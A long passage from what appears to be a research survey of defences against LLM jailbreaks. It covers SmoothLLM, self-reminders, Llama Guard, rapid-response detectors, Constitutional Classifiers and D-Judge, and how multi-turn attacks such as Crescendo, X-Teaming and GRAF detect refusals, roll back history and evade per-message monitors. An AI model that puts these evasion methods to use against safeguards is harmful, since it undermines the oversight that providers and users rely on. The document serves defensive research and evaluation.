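A good paraphrase keeps the meaning of a natural-language template. If the rewritten prompt still describes a staff training exercise and asks for a till receipt with no remarks, the attack may work as before. The 2024 paper on out-of-distribution settings found that paraphrasing generally made its attacks less successful, though the size of the effect varied between models. Paraphrasing could even help the attacker. Shen and colleagues made old templates work again by changing a tenth of the words, so a paraphraser placed in front of a safeguard that recognizes known wording might disguise the template.

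### Random changes and a vote

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, also rely on the fragility of suffixes, but they alter the characters instead of the phrasing. Their defence works in three steps:

1. It makes several copies of the prompt and randomly changes a small percentage of the characters in each.
2. The target answers every copy, and a judge decides whether each answer is harmful.
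3. If more than half the answers are harmful, the user gets one of the harmful ones. Otherwise the user gets one of the others.

Let α be the probability that an altered copy fails to jailbreak the target. With N copies, where N is even, the defence stops the attack with probability

Σ C(N, t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)^(N − t), summed from t = N/2 to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and α = 0.8, the defence works 99% of the time. With α = 0.3 it works only 15% of the time, which is worse than sending a single altered copy. The vote strengthens whichever result is more common, so everything depends on whether a few typos usually break the attack.

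Changing 10% of the characters in a GCG suffix brought its success rate below 1%. With the full defence, using more than six altered copies of the prompt, the rate fell from 98% to under 1% on Vicuna and from 51% to under 1% on Llama 2.

Readable prompts were harder to stop. Robey and colleagues tested SmoothLLM against PAIR, in which an attacker model writes a prompt in ordinary language and revises it until it works. The defence halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, and cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. Across four models the reduction was 60%, compared with 32% for a perplexity filter. Many of these prompts probably survived because a language model, like a person, can still read a sentence with a few wrong letters.

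The defence multiplies the number of queries by the number of copies, although Robey and colleagues got much of the benefit with only two copies. Here too, the drawback was measured as lost accuracy, not as wrongly refused requests. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, with 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's score fell from 76.7% to 70.3% and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%. One variation, in which the target answers the original prompt if the vote finds no jailbreak, avoided the loss on a different test. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) still considers random typos a poor trade-off and instead uses changes that preserve the meaning.

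Changing more characters in a prompt does not always give more protection. When Robey and colleagues changed too many, the target often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and some judges counted that reply as a successful attack.

### Reminders around the user's message

The self-reminder, which Xie and colleagues proposed in 2023, is simpler still because it needs no second model and no calculation. The provider's software wraps the user's message in a fixed instruction telling the model to answer responsibly.

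A reminder placed after the user's message exploits the attacker's assumption that the model will read nothing else before replying. In the shop example, the attacker's message ends by asking for a till receipt with no remarks. If the provider adds a line after it saying that staff codes are confidential, the model reads that line just before it starts its reply. In Wei and colleagues' terms, the reminder adds weight to the safety side of two competing objectives. A context-free attacker can't respond to the reminder, but one who knows about it beforehand can write a template that allows for it.

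The published evidence leaves this second possibility open. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) lists Xie and colleagues' work among studies that tested defences on fixed collections of known prompts, or on standard search methods not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues did not re-test the self-reminder, but they did re-test RPO, a closely related defence in which a program searches for the protective wording that works best against a set of attacks. Attacks adapted to RPO succeeded at least 96% of the time. They conclude that a carefully tuned prompt can block a fixed set of attacks but does not generalize to others.

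A reminder adds only a few tokens to each message. But it could make a model more hesitant to answer harmless requests, so a fair test has to include some harmless requests.

### Classifiers that check prompts and replies

A classifier such as Meta's Llama Guard reads a prompt or a reply and estimates the probability that it is unsafe. If the estimate is too high, the provider's software blocks the text and shows a refusal.

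Checking prompts works best on attacks that state the forbidden request openly, as many templates do by putting it in the slot in plain words. Checking replies depends much less on the attacker's wording, because even a disguised request has to produce the forbidden answer to succeed, and a classifier may recognize that answer.

Fixed chains are harder to catch for a classifier that checks each message separately. Each step is written to seem mild on its own, so the messages may all pass. The replies may pass too. In the two-halves chain, each reply contains part of a code that a classifier can't interpret without the question.

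Developers train some detectors specifically to recognize jailbreak prompts, using a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks. Such a detector learns whatever separates the two groups in its training data. If most of the known attacks mention the same characters or forbid refusals in the same phrases, the detector can do very well by recognizing those names and phrases. It may then miss a new template that uses the same idea in different words. Testing the detector on public prompts will not reveal this weakness, because those prompts share the familiar names and phrases.

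Lowering the detector's threshold would catch more new attacks, but also more of the harmless role-play prompts that resemble them. Nasr and colleagues similarly note that many of the attacks that got past the detectors they tested did not look harmful.

### Detectors updated from a few examples

A provider can update a detector as soon as a new template gets past it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works when the provider has seen only one successful example of each type of attack. A language model uses the example to write up to 1,000 similar prompts aimed at other harmful requests. The provider then trains the detector on these and on harmless prompts.

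Updating a detector with known templates exploits their main attraction, which is that people can reuse them. The first few users of a template may get their answers, but everyone who copies it after the update sends a prompt that the detector can recognise. The larger template families in Shen and colleagues' collection circulated for months, so a quick update could make a template useless for most of that time.

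Peng and colleagues tested six types of attack, including many-shot prompts, encoded requests and two methods that adapt to the target's replies, on GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with Llama Guard 2 checking the prompts. Retraining Llama Guard 2 worked best of the five defences they compared. On average, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on new prompts of the same types and by 93.6% on variants absent from the retraining data, such as Morse code in place of another encoding.

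Without the generated prompts, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time against the retrained guard, counting both familiar and unfamiliar variants. With 1,000 generated prompts for each type of attack, they succeeded about 1.3% of the time. Another of the five methods had a language model write text-matching rules from the examples. These rules cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than fifteenfold but worked much less well on unfamiliar ones, as one would expect because they rely on wording.

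Peng and colleagues measured wrongful refusals on a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. They adjusted the retrained guard to keep its previous refusal rate and report only a minimal increase in wrongful refusals. They add that this result may make the method look better than it is, because the retraining also taught the guard what prompts from that collection look like.

The approach works only if the provider can recognize a jailbreak after the event, and it does nothing about the answers users got before the update. This matters less when an attack needs weeks of help from the model than when a single answer is enough. The unseen variants closely resembled the known attacks. A template based on a new idea would need its own example, and Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the updating works may be able to design attacks that avoid it.

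### A re-test on readable attacks

*D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared three of these defences on GPT-4o, using 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench collection and five multi-turn attacks written in ordinary language. The table gives attack success rates.

| Attack | No defence | Paraphrasing | SmoothLLM | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 81.8% | 79.9% | 73.6% | 71.1% |
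| Chain of Attack | 75.5% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 37.1% | 30.8% | 35.2% | 25.8% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 24.1% | 19.5% | 21.5% | 17.0% |
| X-Teaming | 73.0% | 70.4% | 72.2% | 62.4% |
| Average | 58.3% | 54.6% | 55.2% | 48.1% |

Paraphrasing and SmoothLLM, which had nearly eliminated suffix attacks on Vicuna in 2023, lowered the average attack success rate by less than four percentage points. Llama Guard 3 lowered the rate by about 11 points for four of the five attacks. Qwen3Guard, a newer classifier, was the best existing defence and lowered the average to 40.4%.

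These results do not show how fixed chains would perform, because in every attack Gong and colleagues ran, including ActorBreaker, the attacker used a judge's scores of the target's replies to revise its prompts. If paraphrasing spoiled a step, the attacker could try again. The attacks may have survived because readable text withstands rewording and typos, or because the attacker recovered from the damage. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but running the same scripts without revisions would.

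The results also call for caution because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is well behind current models. Gong and colleagues were also comparing these defences with one of their own, which rewrites the target's replies to mislead an attacker who reads them. They had a sensible reason for choosing attacks that use feedback, but that choice puts defences designed for fixed text at a disadvantage.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

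Nasr and colleagues object to how researchers test defences. A defence that stops a fixed set of published attacks has only been shown to stop those attacks, and its developers have often used the same kind of attack to design it. They argue that researchers should test a defence against an attacker who knows how it works, adapts the attack to it and has plenty of computing power.

They re-tested 12 published defences this way. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

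| Type of defence | Number | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Protective prompts | 3 | above 95% |
| Training against known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Detectors | 4 | above 90% on three, 71% on one |
| Hidden checks that the attacker is not supposed to know about | 2 | one bypassed in every case; 76% on the other, rising to 95% when the attacker knew the details |

More than 500 people also competed to break some of the same defences. Together they succeeded in every scenario, while the static attack that Nasr and colleagues used for comparison succeeded in none.

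That comparison supports both sides. The defences did stop the pre-written attack. It also shows how little this says about a determined attacker.

The results don't apply directly to the defences described above, because none of them was among the 12. Two of the 12, RPO and a training method called Circuit Breakers, were tested against jailbreaks, and the other ten against prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues also used different tests for different defences and warn against ranking them by these figures. But the protective prompts and detectors they broke work on the same principles as the self-reminder and Llama Guard, so there is little reason to expect those two to resist attacks much better.

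Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that a defence is worth having if it makes attacks much more expensive, even if it isn't unbreakable, because real attackers usually have limited budgets and can't inspect a provider's filters. Nasr and colleagues reject this argument when a few days of ordinary computing would be enough to overcome the defence, but they accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

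A test on fixed prompts is realistic for an attacker who pastes a template from a website, but an attacker who writes templates can study the defence first. That attacker might use thousands of queries to find a prompt that gets past a particular filter, then post it online for others to paste as an ordinary context-free template. This would be a serious problem only if the prompt worked on many requests. Nasr and colleagues' results don't establish that, because their main attack on the two jailbreak defences searched for a separate prompt for each request.

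### Layered classifiers

Nasr and colleagues say that stacking more detectors does not solve the underlying problem. Anthropic's work on classifiers is the main evidence that a layered system can still resist attacks well.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which has one classifier for prompts and another for replies. Anthropic starts with a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, the "constitution", and uses it to generate many training examples. To cover a new threat, it can change the list and generate more examples. The classifiers therefore learn about forbidden subjects as well as the wording of known attacks, which should make them less dependent on public templates.

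The two classifiers complement each other. The reply classifier checks the text as the model produces it, and *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it blocks many common universal jailbreaks, including many-shot prompts and GCG suffixes. An attacker might try to evade it by asking for the answer in a disguised form, a request the prompt classifier is meant to catch. A template's prewritten text has to get past both classifiers and the model's own training.

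*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) presents a more accurate successor. A lightweight classifier screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more compute. Jain and colleagues recommended a similar approach for perplexity filters, in which a flag leads to a closer look instead of an immediate refusal. The new system also applies simple classifiers to the model's internal activity. Together, these changes reduce the compute needed to a fortieth of what a single large classifier uses.

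The system refuses one in 2,000 production requests, while Jain and colleagues' basic perplexity filter flagged about one in 16 harmless instructions. The figures come from different kinds of traffic, but a gap this large matters to a provider handling millions of messages.

In more than 1,700 hours of trying to break the defended model, testers found no attack that got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. This is a much harder test than a list of old templates, and closer to what Nasr and colleagues ask for. But it also sets a high bar for attackers, because an attack that got answers to only seven questions, or to all eight in less detail, would not have counted. UK AISI's universal jailbreaks on GPT-5.6 Sol, another model with several layers of protection, show that skilled testers with inside information can still get through such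 systems.

The new classifiers read each reply together with the whole conversation, which is the most relevant change for fixed chains. Perez and Sharma say the previous generation was vulnerable because it examined replies in isolation. If the shop assistant joined the two halves of its discount code, a check of that reply alone would cover only a short string of letters and numbers, whereas a classifier that had also read the earlier messages could work out what the string was for.

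## What recovery requires and what a defender can withhold

Unlike a fixed script, an attack that recovers from refusals needs a way to detect the refusal, choose the next step, keep track of the original goal and decide when to stop. Each of these depends on information or access that the provider partly controls, so a provider can sometimes make recovery harder without recognising the attack. Withholding that information or access does not stop a template that works on the first try.

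### Three attacks that can recover

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) automates Crescendo with a program in which GPT-4 writes each question after reading the target's last reply. Tang and colleagues' GRAF attack starts from a complete chain and keeps revising it. *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among language models that plan the conversation, write the messages, score the replies and reword messages that do badly.

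| Attack | When a step fails | When a step succeeds | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | removes the refused exchange from the target's history and writes a new question | writes the next question | ten rewordings, ten rounds |
| GRAF | rewords the step; if the target still refuses, drops the exchange and revises the remaining steps | revises all the remaining steps | a maximum number of attempts |
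| X-Teaming | rewords the message up to four times | moves to the next step of the plan | seven turns, ten plans |

GRAF replans even when nothing has gone wrong, because an accepted reply may still make the next planned question a poor fit. X-Teaming replans later. If a plan runs out before the target has given the forbidden answer and turns remain, the planner extends it using the conversation so far and the scores. If that also fails, the program can start another plan. Mastermind also plans, acts and reviews the results in a loop.

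### Noticing a refusal and telling it from a deviation

In the Crescendo program, a separate judge checks after each reply whether the target refused or a filter intervened. In GRAF, the model that writes the attack makes this check. X-Teaming has no separate test for refusals; its verifier scores each reply from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 covers both refusals and irrelevant replies.

If the shop assistant declines to discuss the till, the attacker might reword the question. If it says it only deals with deliveries, rewording is pointless and the attacker needs a different question. A score of 1 doesn't show the program which reply it received.

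X-Teaming also rewords a message only when the score falls. If the target refuses twice in a row, both replies score 1, so under the published rule the second refusal doesn't trigger a rewording and the conversation moves on.

The judges make mistakes too. Russinovich and colleagues found that their success judge, itself a safety-trained model, sometimes agreed that a reply had completed the task but marked it as a failure because the content was unsafe. They added a second judge to check the first one's reasoning, which reduced these errors but introduced a few new ones. X-Teaming's verifier agreed with one standard classifier 84.5% of the time and with Llama Guard 3 69.1% of the time. Such errors affect only the reported result in a fixed chain, but they can misdirect the rest of the conversation when an attack uses the scores to choose its next message.

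A provider can make refusals harder to notice by giving partial answers, as GPT-5 does. It can also show the same notice whether the model or a filter stopped the request. The Crescendo program records which one stopped it, and a uniform notice would remove that information. But a customer whose harmless question was blocked would also learn less about what to change.

### Choosing what to repair

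Rewording helps if a particular phrase triggered the refusal. Rollback helps if the refusal makes later refusals more likely, and replanning helps if the rest of the chain no longer fits. To choose well, the attacker needs to know why the step failed, which a short refusal rarely reveals. GRAF therefore starts with the repair that takes the least work and moves to the next when its attempts at that repair run out.

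Dropping a step that the target refused can set an attack back more than the refusal did. Russinovich and colleagues tested a three-message chain on Llama 2 70B, in which the last message asked for a paragraph containing a swear word. They estimated that the model would accept that message 99.9% of the time after both earlier ones, but only 17.3% of the time if the first was missing. The estimate is rough because it is based on the probability that the reply would begin with "Sure" rather than "I", but it suggests that an attack can't always skip a step the target refuses.

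Rewriting steps also requires a model that will write them. Russinovich and colleagues warn that the attacker model's own safety training can make it refuse. The target's provider has little control over whether that happens, because an attacker can use someone else's model. Rahman and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 32B, which anyone can download and run.

### Whether a provider can prevent rollback

Crescendo's rollback deletes the refused question from the history sent to the target but keeps it in the attacker's log, marked as refused or filtered. The attacker can then avoid repeating the question, while the target has no record of having refused it.

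An API provider usually can't stop a developer's program from leaving out the last exchange, because the program supplies the conversation history. Anthropic's documentation, for example, describes its Messages API as handling "stateless multi-turn conversations".

Some chat products also let users return to an earlier point in a conversation. According to the news article *ChatGPT’s new branching feature is a good reminder*, users can start a new chat from any earlier message and keep the history up to that point, a feature they had requested for years. A marketing team might use it to try several versions of an advertisement, and an attacker can use it to leave a refusal out of the new chat's history.

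An attacker may still be able to roll back a conversation after the model ends it. In August 2025, Anthropic described giving Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat products, mainly as a precaution in case the models' welfare matters. Claude is supposed to do this only when a user asks it to, or as a last resort after several failed attempts to redirect an abusive conversation. The user can't send new messages in the ended chat, which would stop a fixed chain partway through. But they can start another chat immediately, and they can still edit and retry earlier messages in the ended one. Anthropic kept editing available so that people would not lose important long conversations.

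GRAF both goes back a turn and changes what the target said, since it removes safety warnings from the answers it keeps. Chat products with branching and editing let users go back a turn but not change the model's replies, because users can edit only their own messages. An API provider could also block changed replies by checking that those in the history match the ones its model gave. That check alone would not reveal a missing exchange, and it would hinder developers who shorten or correct a history for ordinary reasons.

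Rollback doesn't erase the provider's records, though. Each refused message still reached the provider's servers, so a log of the account's requests can contain every failed attempt even if the current conversation contains none. A monitor that reads only the current conversation will miss them.

### Keeping the goal in view and knowing when to stop

An attack that rewrites its own steps can drift from its original goal. GRAF checks whether its last planned question still matches the original request and, if not, revises the chain until the question matches or the attempts run out. The Crescendo program gives the attacker model the original task at every step, along with its previous questions and summaries of the replies. Both store the goal outside the conversation, where the target can't change it.

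But the provider can affect how the attacker measures progress. X-Teaming stops when a reply scores 5, and GRAF stops when its attacker model classifies a reply as answering the request. If the judge is too generous, the attack stops with something useless, like the shop's public newsletter code. A judge that is too strict lets the attack continue after it has succeeded, sending extra messages that may attract attention.

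### Misleading the attacker's judge

Gong and colleagues designed D-Judge to interfere with this measurement. A small language model rewrites every reply before the user sees it, keeping the meaning but making the text look more harmful to an automatic judge. The attacker's program then treats a useless reply as progress and either builds on it or stops. An inflated early score also becomes the score that later replies have to beat, so real progress can look like a setback.

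To train the rewriter, Gong and colleagues took about 18,000 replies from a public dataset and had a language model produce versions that sounded more or less harmful. Llama Guard scored each version, and another model checked that each version and the original implied each other. The rewriter first learned to turn the milder versions into the harsher ones, then to prefer the version Llama Guard rated most harmful among those with the same meaning. When D-Judge is running, the same check rejects rewrites that change the meaning, and the rewriter can try up to five times.

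D-Judge cut the average success rate of the five multi-turn attacks on GPT-4o described earlier from 58.3% to 8.6%. X-Teaming had the highest success rate against D-Judge, 17.0%, so Gong and colleagues used it for further tests.

| X-Teaming setup | No defence | D-Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.0% | 17.0% |
| Attacker's judge warned that replies may be rewritten | 72.2% | 17.0% |
| Attack continues after a top score | 73.0% | 30.8% |
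| Four-point scale, GPT-4o as the attacker's judge | 51.6% | 6.4% |
| Four-point scale, Gemini 3 Flash as the attacker's judge | 59.8% | 25.3% |
| Four-point scale, GPT-5.4 as the attacker's judge | 65.2% | 34.8% |

The third row shows that part of the effect comes from making attacks stop too soon. Gong and colleagues scored the target's original reply at the point where the attack ended, so if a misleading score stopped an attack early, it counted as a failure. An attacker who keeps going does nearly twice as well, and one with a newer judge does about as well as that. D-Judge still reduced the success rate in every row. A version trained to make replies look less harmful reduced it to 34.8%, so the defence doesn't depend on pushing the scores in one direction.

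D-Judge also worked with other targets. X-Teaming's success rate fell from 11.0% to 2.6% on GPT-5.4 and from 88.6% to 20.1% on Llama 3.3 70B. On the smaller Llama 3 8B, the five attacks had an average success rate of 17.0% with Circuit Breakers alone and 3.0% with D-Judge added.

However, D-Judge doesn't block forbidden answers. It rewords them, so an attacker still gets the same information. It also can't mislead a person who reads the replies directly instead of relying on an automatic judge. Gong and colleagues say the method is unlikely to work against prompts that an attacker has already perfected on another model, as is the case in many context-free attacks. A template that works on the first message will still work, and the answer may come back in more direct language.

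### What the rewriting costs ordinary users

D-Judge rewrites the replies to all users because it doesn't identify attackers. On MT-Bench, a general test of conversation scored out of 10, it lowered GPT-4's average from 8.99 to 8.34. The largest losses were in writing and the humanities, with none in maths or coding. A language model scores MT-Bench, and D-Judge is trained to influence such models, so the true loss may be smaller. Scores hardly changed on a test of following precise instructions, which doesn't rely on a judge's opinion.

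Rewriting also adds about four seconds to a 500-token answer, not counting the check on meaning. The rewriter takes 5.4 milliseconds per token and averages 1.5 tries per reply in ordinary conversations.

Neither test measures whether cautious wording is preserved. In one published example, a user asks about illegal copying, and the original reply describes how some people do it and what penalties they risk. The rewrite turns this into an instruction to do it and accept the penalties, and it passed the check. When Gong and colleagues had people review 100 rewrites, about one in ten of those that the check accepted did not contain the same amount of usable information as the original. Even when the information is unchanged, a user asking about medicine or law may need the "might" that the rewriter removes.

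### Monitoring a whole conversation

A provider can also look for signs of recovery, such as repeated refusals and new attempts on the same subject. But a monitor that can read the whole history won't necessarily use it well. Gong and colleagues tested two existing monitors that track risk from turn to turn, and these monitors lowered the average success rate of the five attacks only to 50.2% and 54.2%. Qwen3Guard, which judges each exchange separately, did better than either.

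*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports an even weaker result for a monitor that adds up evidence of harm over the conversation. Of 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak, and the monitor caught 12.1% of those. It also raised an alarm in 15.1% of the other conversations. The attacks used polite messages whose harm lay in the overall framing, so each message gave the monitor little evidence to add up.

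In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) tried to predict trouble from the shape of a conversation. They turned each message into a list of numbers, treated the conversation as a path through the resulting space, and measured features such as how far it travelled and how often it changed direction. Their data came from 7,525 automated Crescendo attacks on four open models.

The first results were almost perfect, but mainly because failed attacks used all eight permitted turns, while successful ones ended after 3.3 on average. When Ozmen and Majumdar compared only the first six turns of conversations that had lasted that long, the prediction score (AUROC) fell from 0.99 to between 0.65 and 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some signal remained after only two turns, so an early warning may be possible. However, the classifier learned to tell successful attacks from failed ones,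 not attacks from honest conversations, which is what a provider needs.

### Rate limits, bans and links between accounts

Recovery takes extra messages, so usage limits affect it more than they affect a single template. In the standard setup, Crescendo runs ten times for up to ten rounds each, or up to 100 messages for one forbidden request. X-Teaming could send up to 350 if all ten plans run to seven turns and every message needs four rewordings.

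Those are maximums. X-Teaming's successful conversations took about four turns, although failed plans may have come first. A rate limit low enough to interrupt a four-turn conversation would make a chat product useless, so rate limits mostly slow down attackers who keep failing.

Limiting retries is also difficult. In the earlier example of a five-step chain with one weak step, the first retry raises the success rate from 33% to 49% if attempts are independent. That is more than half of the gain from three retries, and a provider could hardly forbid the first.

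Bans also hinder an attacker in later conversations. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes automated systems that flag accounts or conversations and trained staff who then review them in context. OpenAI may disable the account, ban the same person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Its usage policies also forbid attempts to get around its safeguards, so persistent retries can themselves violate those policies.

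An attacker can respond by using several accounts. Li and colleagues conclude in their survey that reliably detecting a harmful task split across sessions requires linking those sessions, because each session alone may contain too little evidence.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that does this without knowing who owns each account. It works in four steps:

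1. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score.
2. The system groups the request with similar ones from all users.
3. If the request is fairly suspicious, or its group has collected enough suspicious requests from different sessions, the system selects the most relevant ones.
4. A language model reads them together and decides whether to allow the new request.

Most requests never reach the last step, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay. When cyberattacks were split between accounts in simulated traffic, the system caught them about 30% earlier than an ordinary monitor did. Its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, and a real provider has far more harmless traffic than the simulation did.

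Brown and colleagues found that the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks during two months of testing by people who knew how it worked. Attackers tend to reuse variations of the same prompt on different accounts, and the monitor groups these together. A similar monitor could therefore help against shared templates as well as retries, even when each copy comes from a new user.

*TwinGate* (2026) also presents a defence for traffic that the provider can't trace to particular users. The alternative is to require stronger proof of identity. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) notes that this would make accounts easier to link but reduce access and privacy.

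### Honest users who rephrase

A customer who asks the shop assistant for "the discount code" may mean the public one in the newsletter. If the assistant refuses, the customer will probably explain what they meant and ask again, perhaps by editing the first message instead of sending a second. An attacker might write exactly the same thing, and nothing in the conversation would then distinguish the two.

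Because attacks are rare, a rule that treats rephrasing after a refusal as suspicious would mostly catch honest people. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations are attacks. If rephrasing after a refusal occurs in 90% of attacks and 1% of honest conversations, the rule flags 90 attacks and 999 honest conversations, so only about one flag in 12 is correct.

Waiting for more evidence makes the rule much more accurate. If it requires four rephrasings, it might flag 50 attacks and 20 honest conversations. But by then the attacker has already had the first few retries, which are the most valuable. These numbers are invented, but any provider that relies on counting retries must choose between acting early and flagging accurately.

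A provider can respond to a flag with something milder than a ban. For accounts that seem riskier, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes making its Astra model refuse a wider range of cybersecurity requests and giving the monitoring systems more context. If OpenAI wrongly put a security researcher in that group, the researcher would get more refusals and have more reason to rephrase requests, which could make the account look even riskier. OpenAI expects the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and says they may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including some that doesn't appear to be about cybersecurity.

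## How much recovery adds in controlled tests

A researcher could measure what recovery adds by running one script twice against the same model, once exactly as written and once adapting it to refusals and unexpected answers. Both runs would use the same number of messages and the same judge. The closest available experiments compare different attacks with each other, or add parts to an attack that already adapts to replies. They suggest that adapting helps, but the size of the benefit is hard to estimate because the number of messages allowed and the choice of judge can change the results just as much.

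### Five attacks with equal budgets

In the most careful of these comparisons, Zhang and colleagues ran five multi-turn attacks on 159 requests from HarmBench. Crescendo and X-Teaming write each message during the conversation. Chain of Attack, ActorBreaker and Foot-in-the-Door start from a script and revise it when a step fails, so none of the five sticks to a fixed script. Qwen 2.5 32B wrote the messages for every attack, and GPT-4o judged the replies.

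The researchers ran each attack once with a generous budget and once with a limited one. The generous budget followed the attack's original paper and allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target. The limited one allowed ten exchanges, at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Both budgets limited conversations to five turns. The researchers scored the results with each attack's usual judge and again with a stricter rule that required three judges to agree. The table gives the attack success rates (ASRs) on GPT-5.

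| Attack | Generous, usual judge | Limited, usual judge | Generous, all three judges | Limited, all three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |

Shrinking the budget did not consistently hurt scripted attacks more than improvised ones. With its usual judge, ActorBreaker, which follows a script, lost more than half of its successes, while Crescendo, which improvises, lost none. X-Teaming also improvises, but it lost more than two-fifths of its successes. Averaged over GPT-5 and three older models, ActorBreaker fell by 29 points, X-Teaming by 23 and Chain of Attack by 20. Foot-in-the-Door, which starts from a script, fell by only 4.

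The limited budget cut ActorBreaker from five chains to one and X-Teaming from ten plans to one, although both could still reword a message that failed. Their success therefore probably fell more because they had no spare scripts than because repair was weaker, and a context-free attacker can write spare scripts too. Chain of Attack's drop may partly reflect lost recovery, because the generous budget had let it keep going back to earlier turns until it succeeded.

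The generous setting raised Crescendo's retries from three per turn to ten, but rewording a message more than three times added almost nothing. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which the first retry brings most of the gain. Extra attempts could still help if they were new conversations, which the generous setting didn't add. Russinovich and colleagues had originally let Crescendo start over up to ten times.

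New conversations did help. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues ran Crescendo's message writer with X-Teaming's repair rules up to 15 times on each request, stopping after the first success. The success rate rose quickly over the first few runs. X-Teaming, which used a different plan for each run, improved more slowly and ended at about the same level. Random variation between runs of one general strategy was thus nearly as useful as a prepared list of different strategies.

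### When three judges have to agree

Changing the judge altered the ranking more than changing the budget did. With the generous budget, Foot-in-the-Door seemed to succeed on 71.1% of requests to GPT-5, but only 12.0% counted as successes when all three judges had to agree. On GPT-4o, its success rate fell from 86.8% to 17.6%, and Chain of Attack's fell from 92.5% to 49.1%. Crescendo's rate fell by at most 9.4 points on any of the four models.

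Two of the three judges, from the Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door papers, give a yes-or-no verdict. The third, which X-Teaming and ActorBreaker also use, rates replies from 1 to 5. With the limited budget, the Chain of Attack judge gave Foot-in-the-Door less than half the success rate that the Foot-in-the-Door judge did, though the two judges gave similar rates for the other attacks. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a judge designed for one attack may overfit to the replies that attack produces. All three judges were GPT-4o with different instructions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviewers.

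This benchmark's best evidence that reading the replies helps comes from its tests with a limited budget and strict judging. In these tests, the two attacks that write messages during the conversation beat the three that start from scripts on all four models. On GPT-4o, Crescendo succeeded on 67.3% of requests and X-Teaming on 59.8%, compared with 44.7% for Chain of Attack, 19.5% for ActorBreaker and 17.6% for Foot-in-the-Door.

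The gaps on GPT-5 are smaller and less certain. X-Teaming leads Crescendo there by 40 requests to 29. If the two results came from separate samples, a 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −2 to 16 percentage points, so it is unclear which attack is better. The attacks also differ in their instructions, examples and general approach, any of which could explain part of the gap between improvised and scripted attacks.

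### Swapping one part at a time

To find out which parts matter, Zhang and colleagues replaced Crescendo's components with those of the other attacks. They first changed the part that writes new messages, then the part that rewords failed ones, then the rules for retrying or moving on. Each test allowed 20 exchanges, and GPT-4o was the only target.

Replacing Crescendo's message writer lowered the success rate substantially. Changes to rewording and to the control rules had smaller effects, though the best choices brought moderate gains. Recovery may still matter, because Crescendo's message writer reads the whole conversation before each turn and can adjust to a refusal or an unexpected answer without a separate repair step. Its advantage could come from this adjustment or from better-written messages. Testing the same writer without access to the replies would separate the two explanations.

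The researchers then combined Crescendo's message writer with X-Teaming's repair and control rules and tested the combination on 21 models. Ordinary Crescendo uses the same message writer, so the difference between the two gives some idea of how much the other parts can add. The combination scored about 16 points higher on average, ranging from 6 points lower on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 37 points higher on Qwen 3.5 Flash. The gain on GPT-4o was only 6 points, so tests on that model alone may have understated the value of good repair on other models. Ordinary Crescendo also does some repair, so these results don't show how much repair adds compared with none.

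### Adding a planner and a controller

The Mastermind attack by Li and colleagues uses several language models. A planner sets out the steps, an executor writes each message after reading the conversation, and a controller checks the replies and can have a message rewritten or the plan changed. Before the attack, the system practises on Llama 3.3 70B with 200 separate requests. Another model turns the successful conversations into general descriptions of what worked and stores them.

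For a new request, the program looks up strategies that succeeded on similar requests and tries different combinations. It represents each combination of the N stored strategies as a list of N ones and zeros, where a one means the strategy is in use. It mixes lists that scored well and randomly changes some entries, much as GPTFuzzer evolves templates. Unlike GPTFuzzer, it works on descriptions of strategies, and the planner and executor produce the wording.

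The researchers measured how much each part contributed on GPT-5, using 50 HarmBench requests and up to ten turns per conversation. The intervals below are 95% Wilson intervals, a standard way to estimate the uncertainty of a percentage from a small sample.

| Version | Successes out of 50 | ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executor alone | 15 | 30% | 19–44% |
| With planner | 23 | 46% | 33–60% |
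| With planner and controller | 28 | 56% | 42–69% |
| With stored strategies as well | 33 | 66% | 52–78% |

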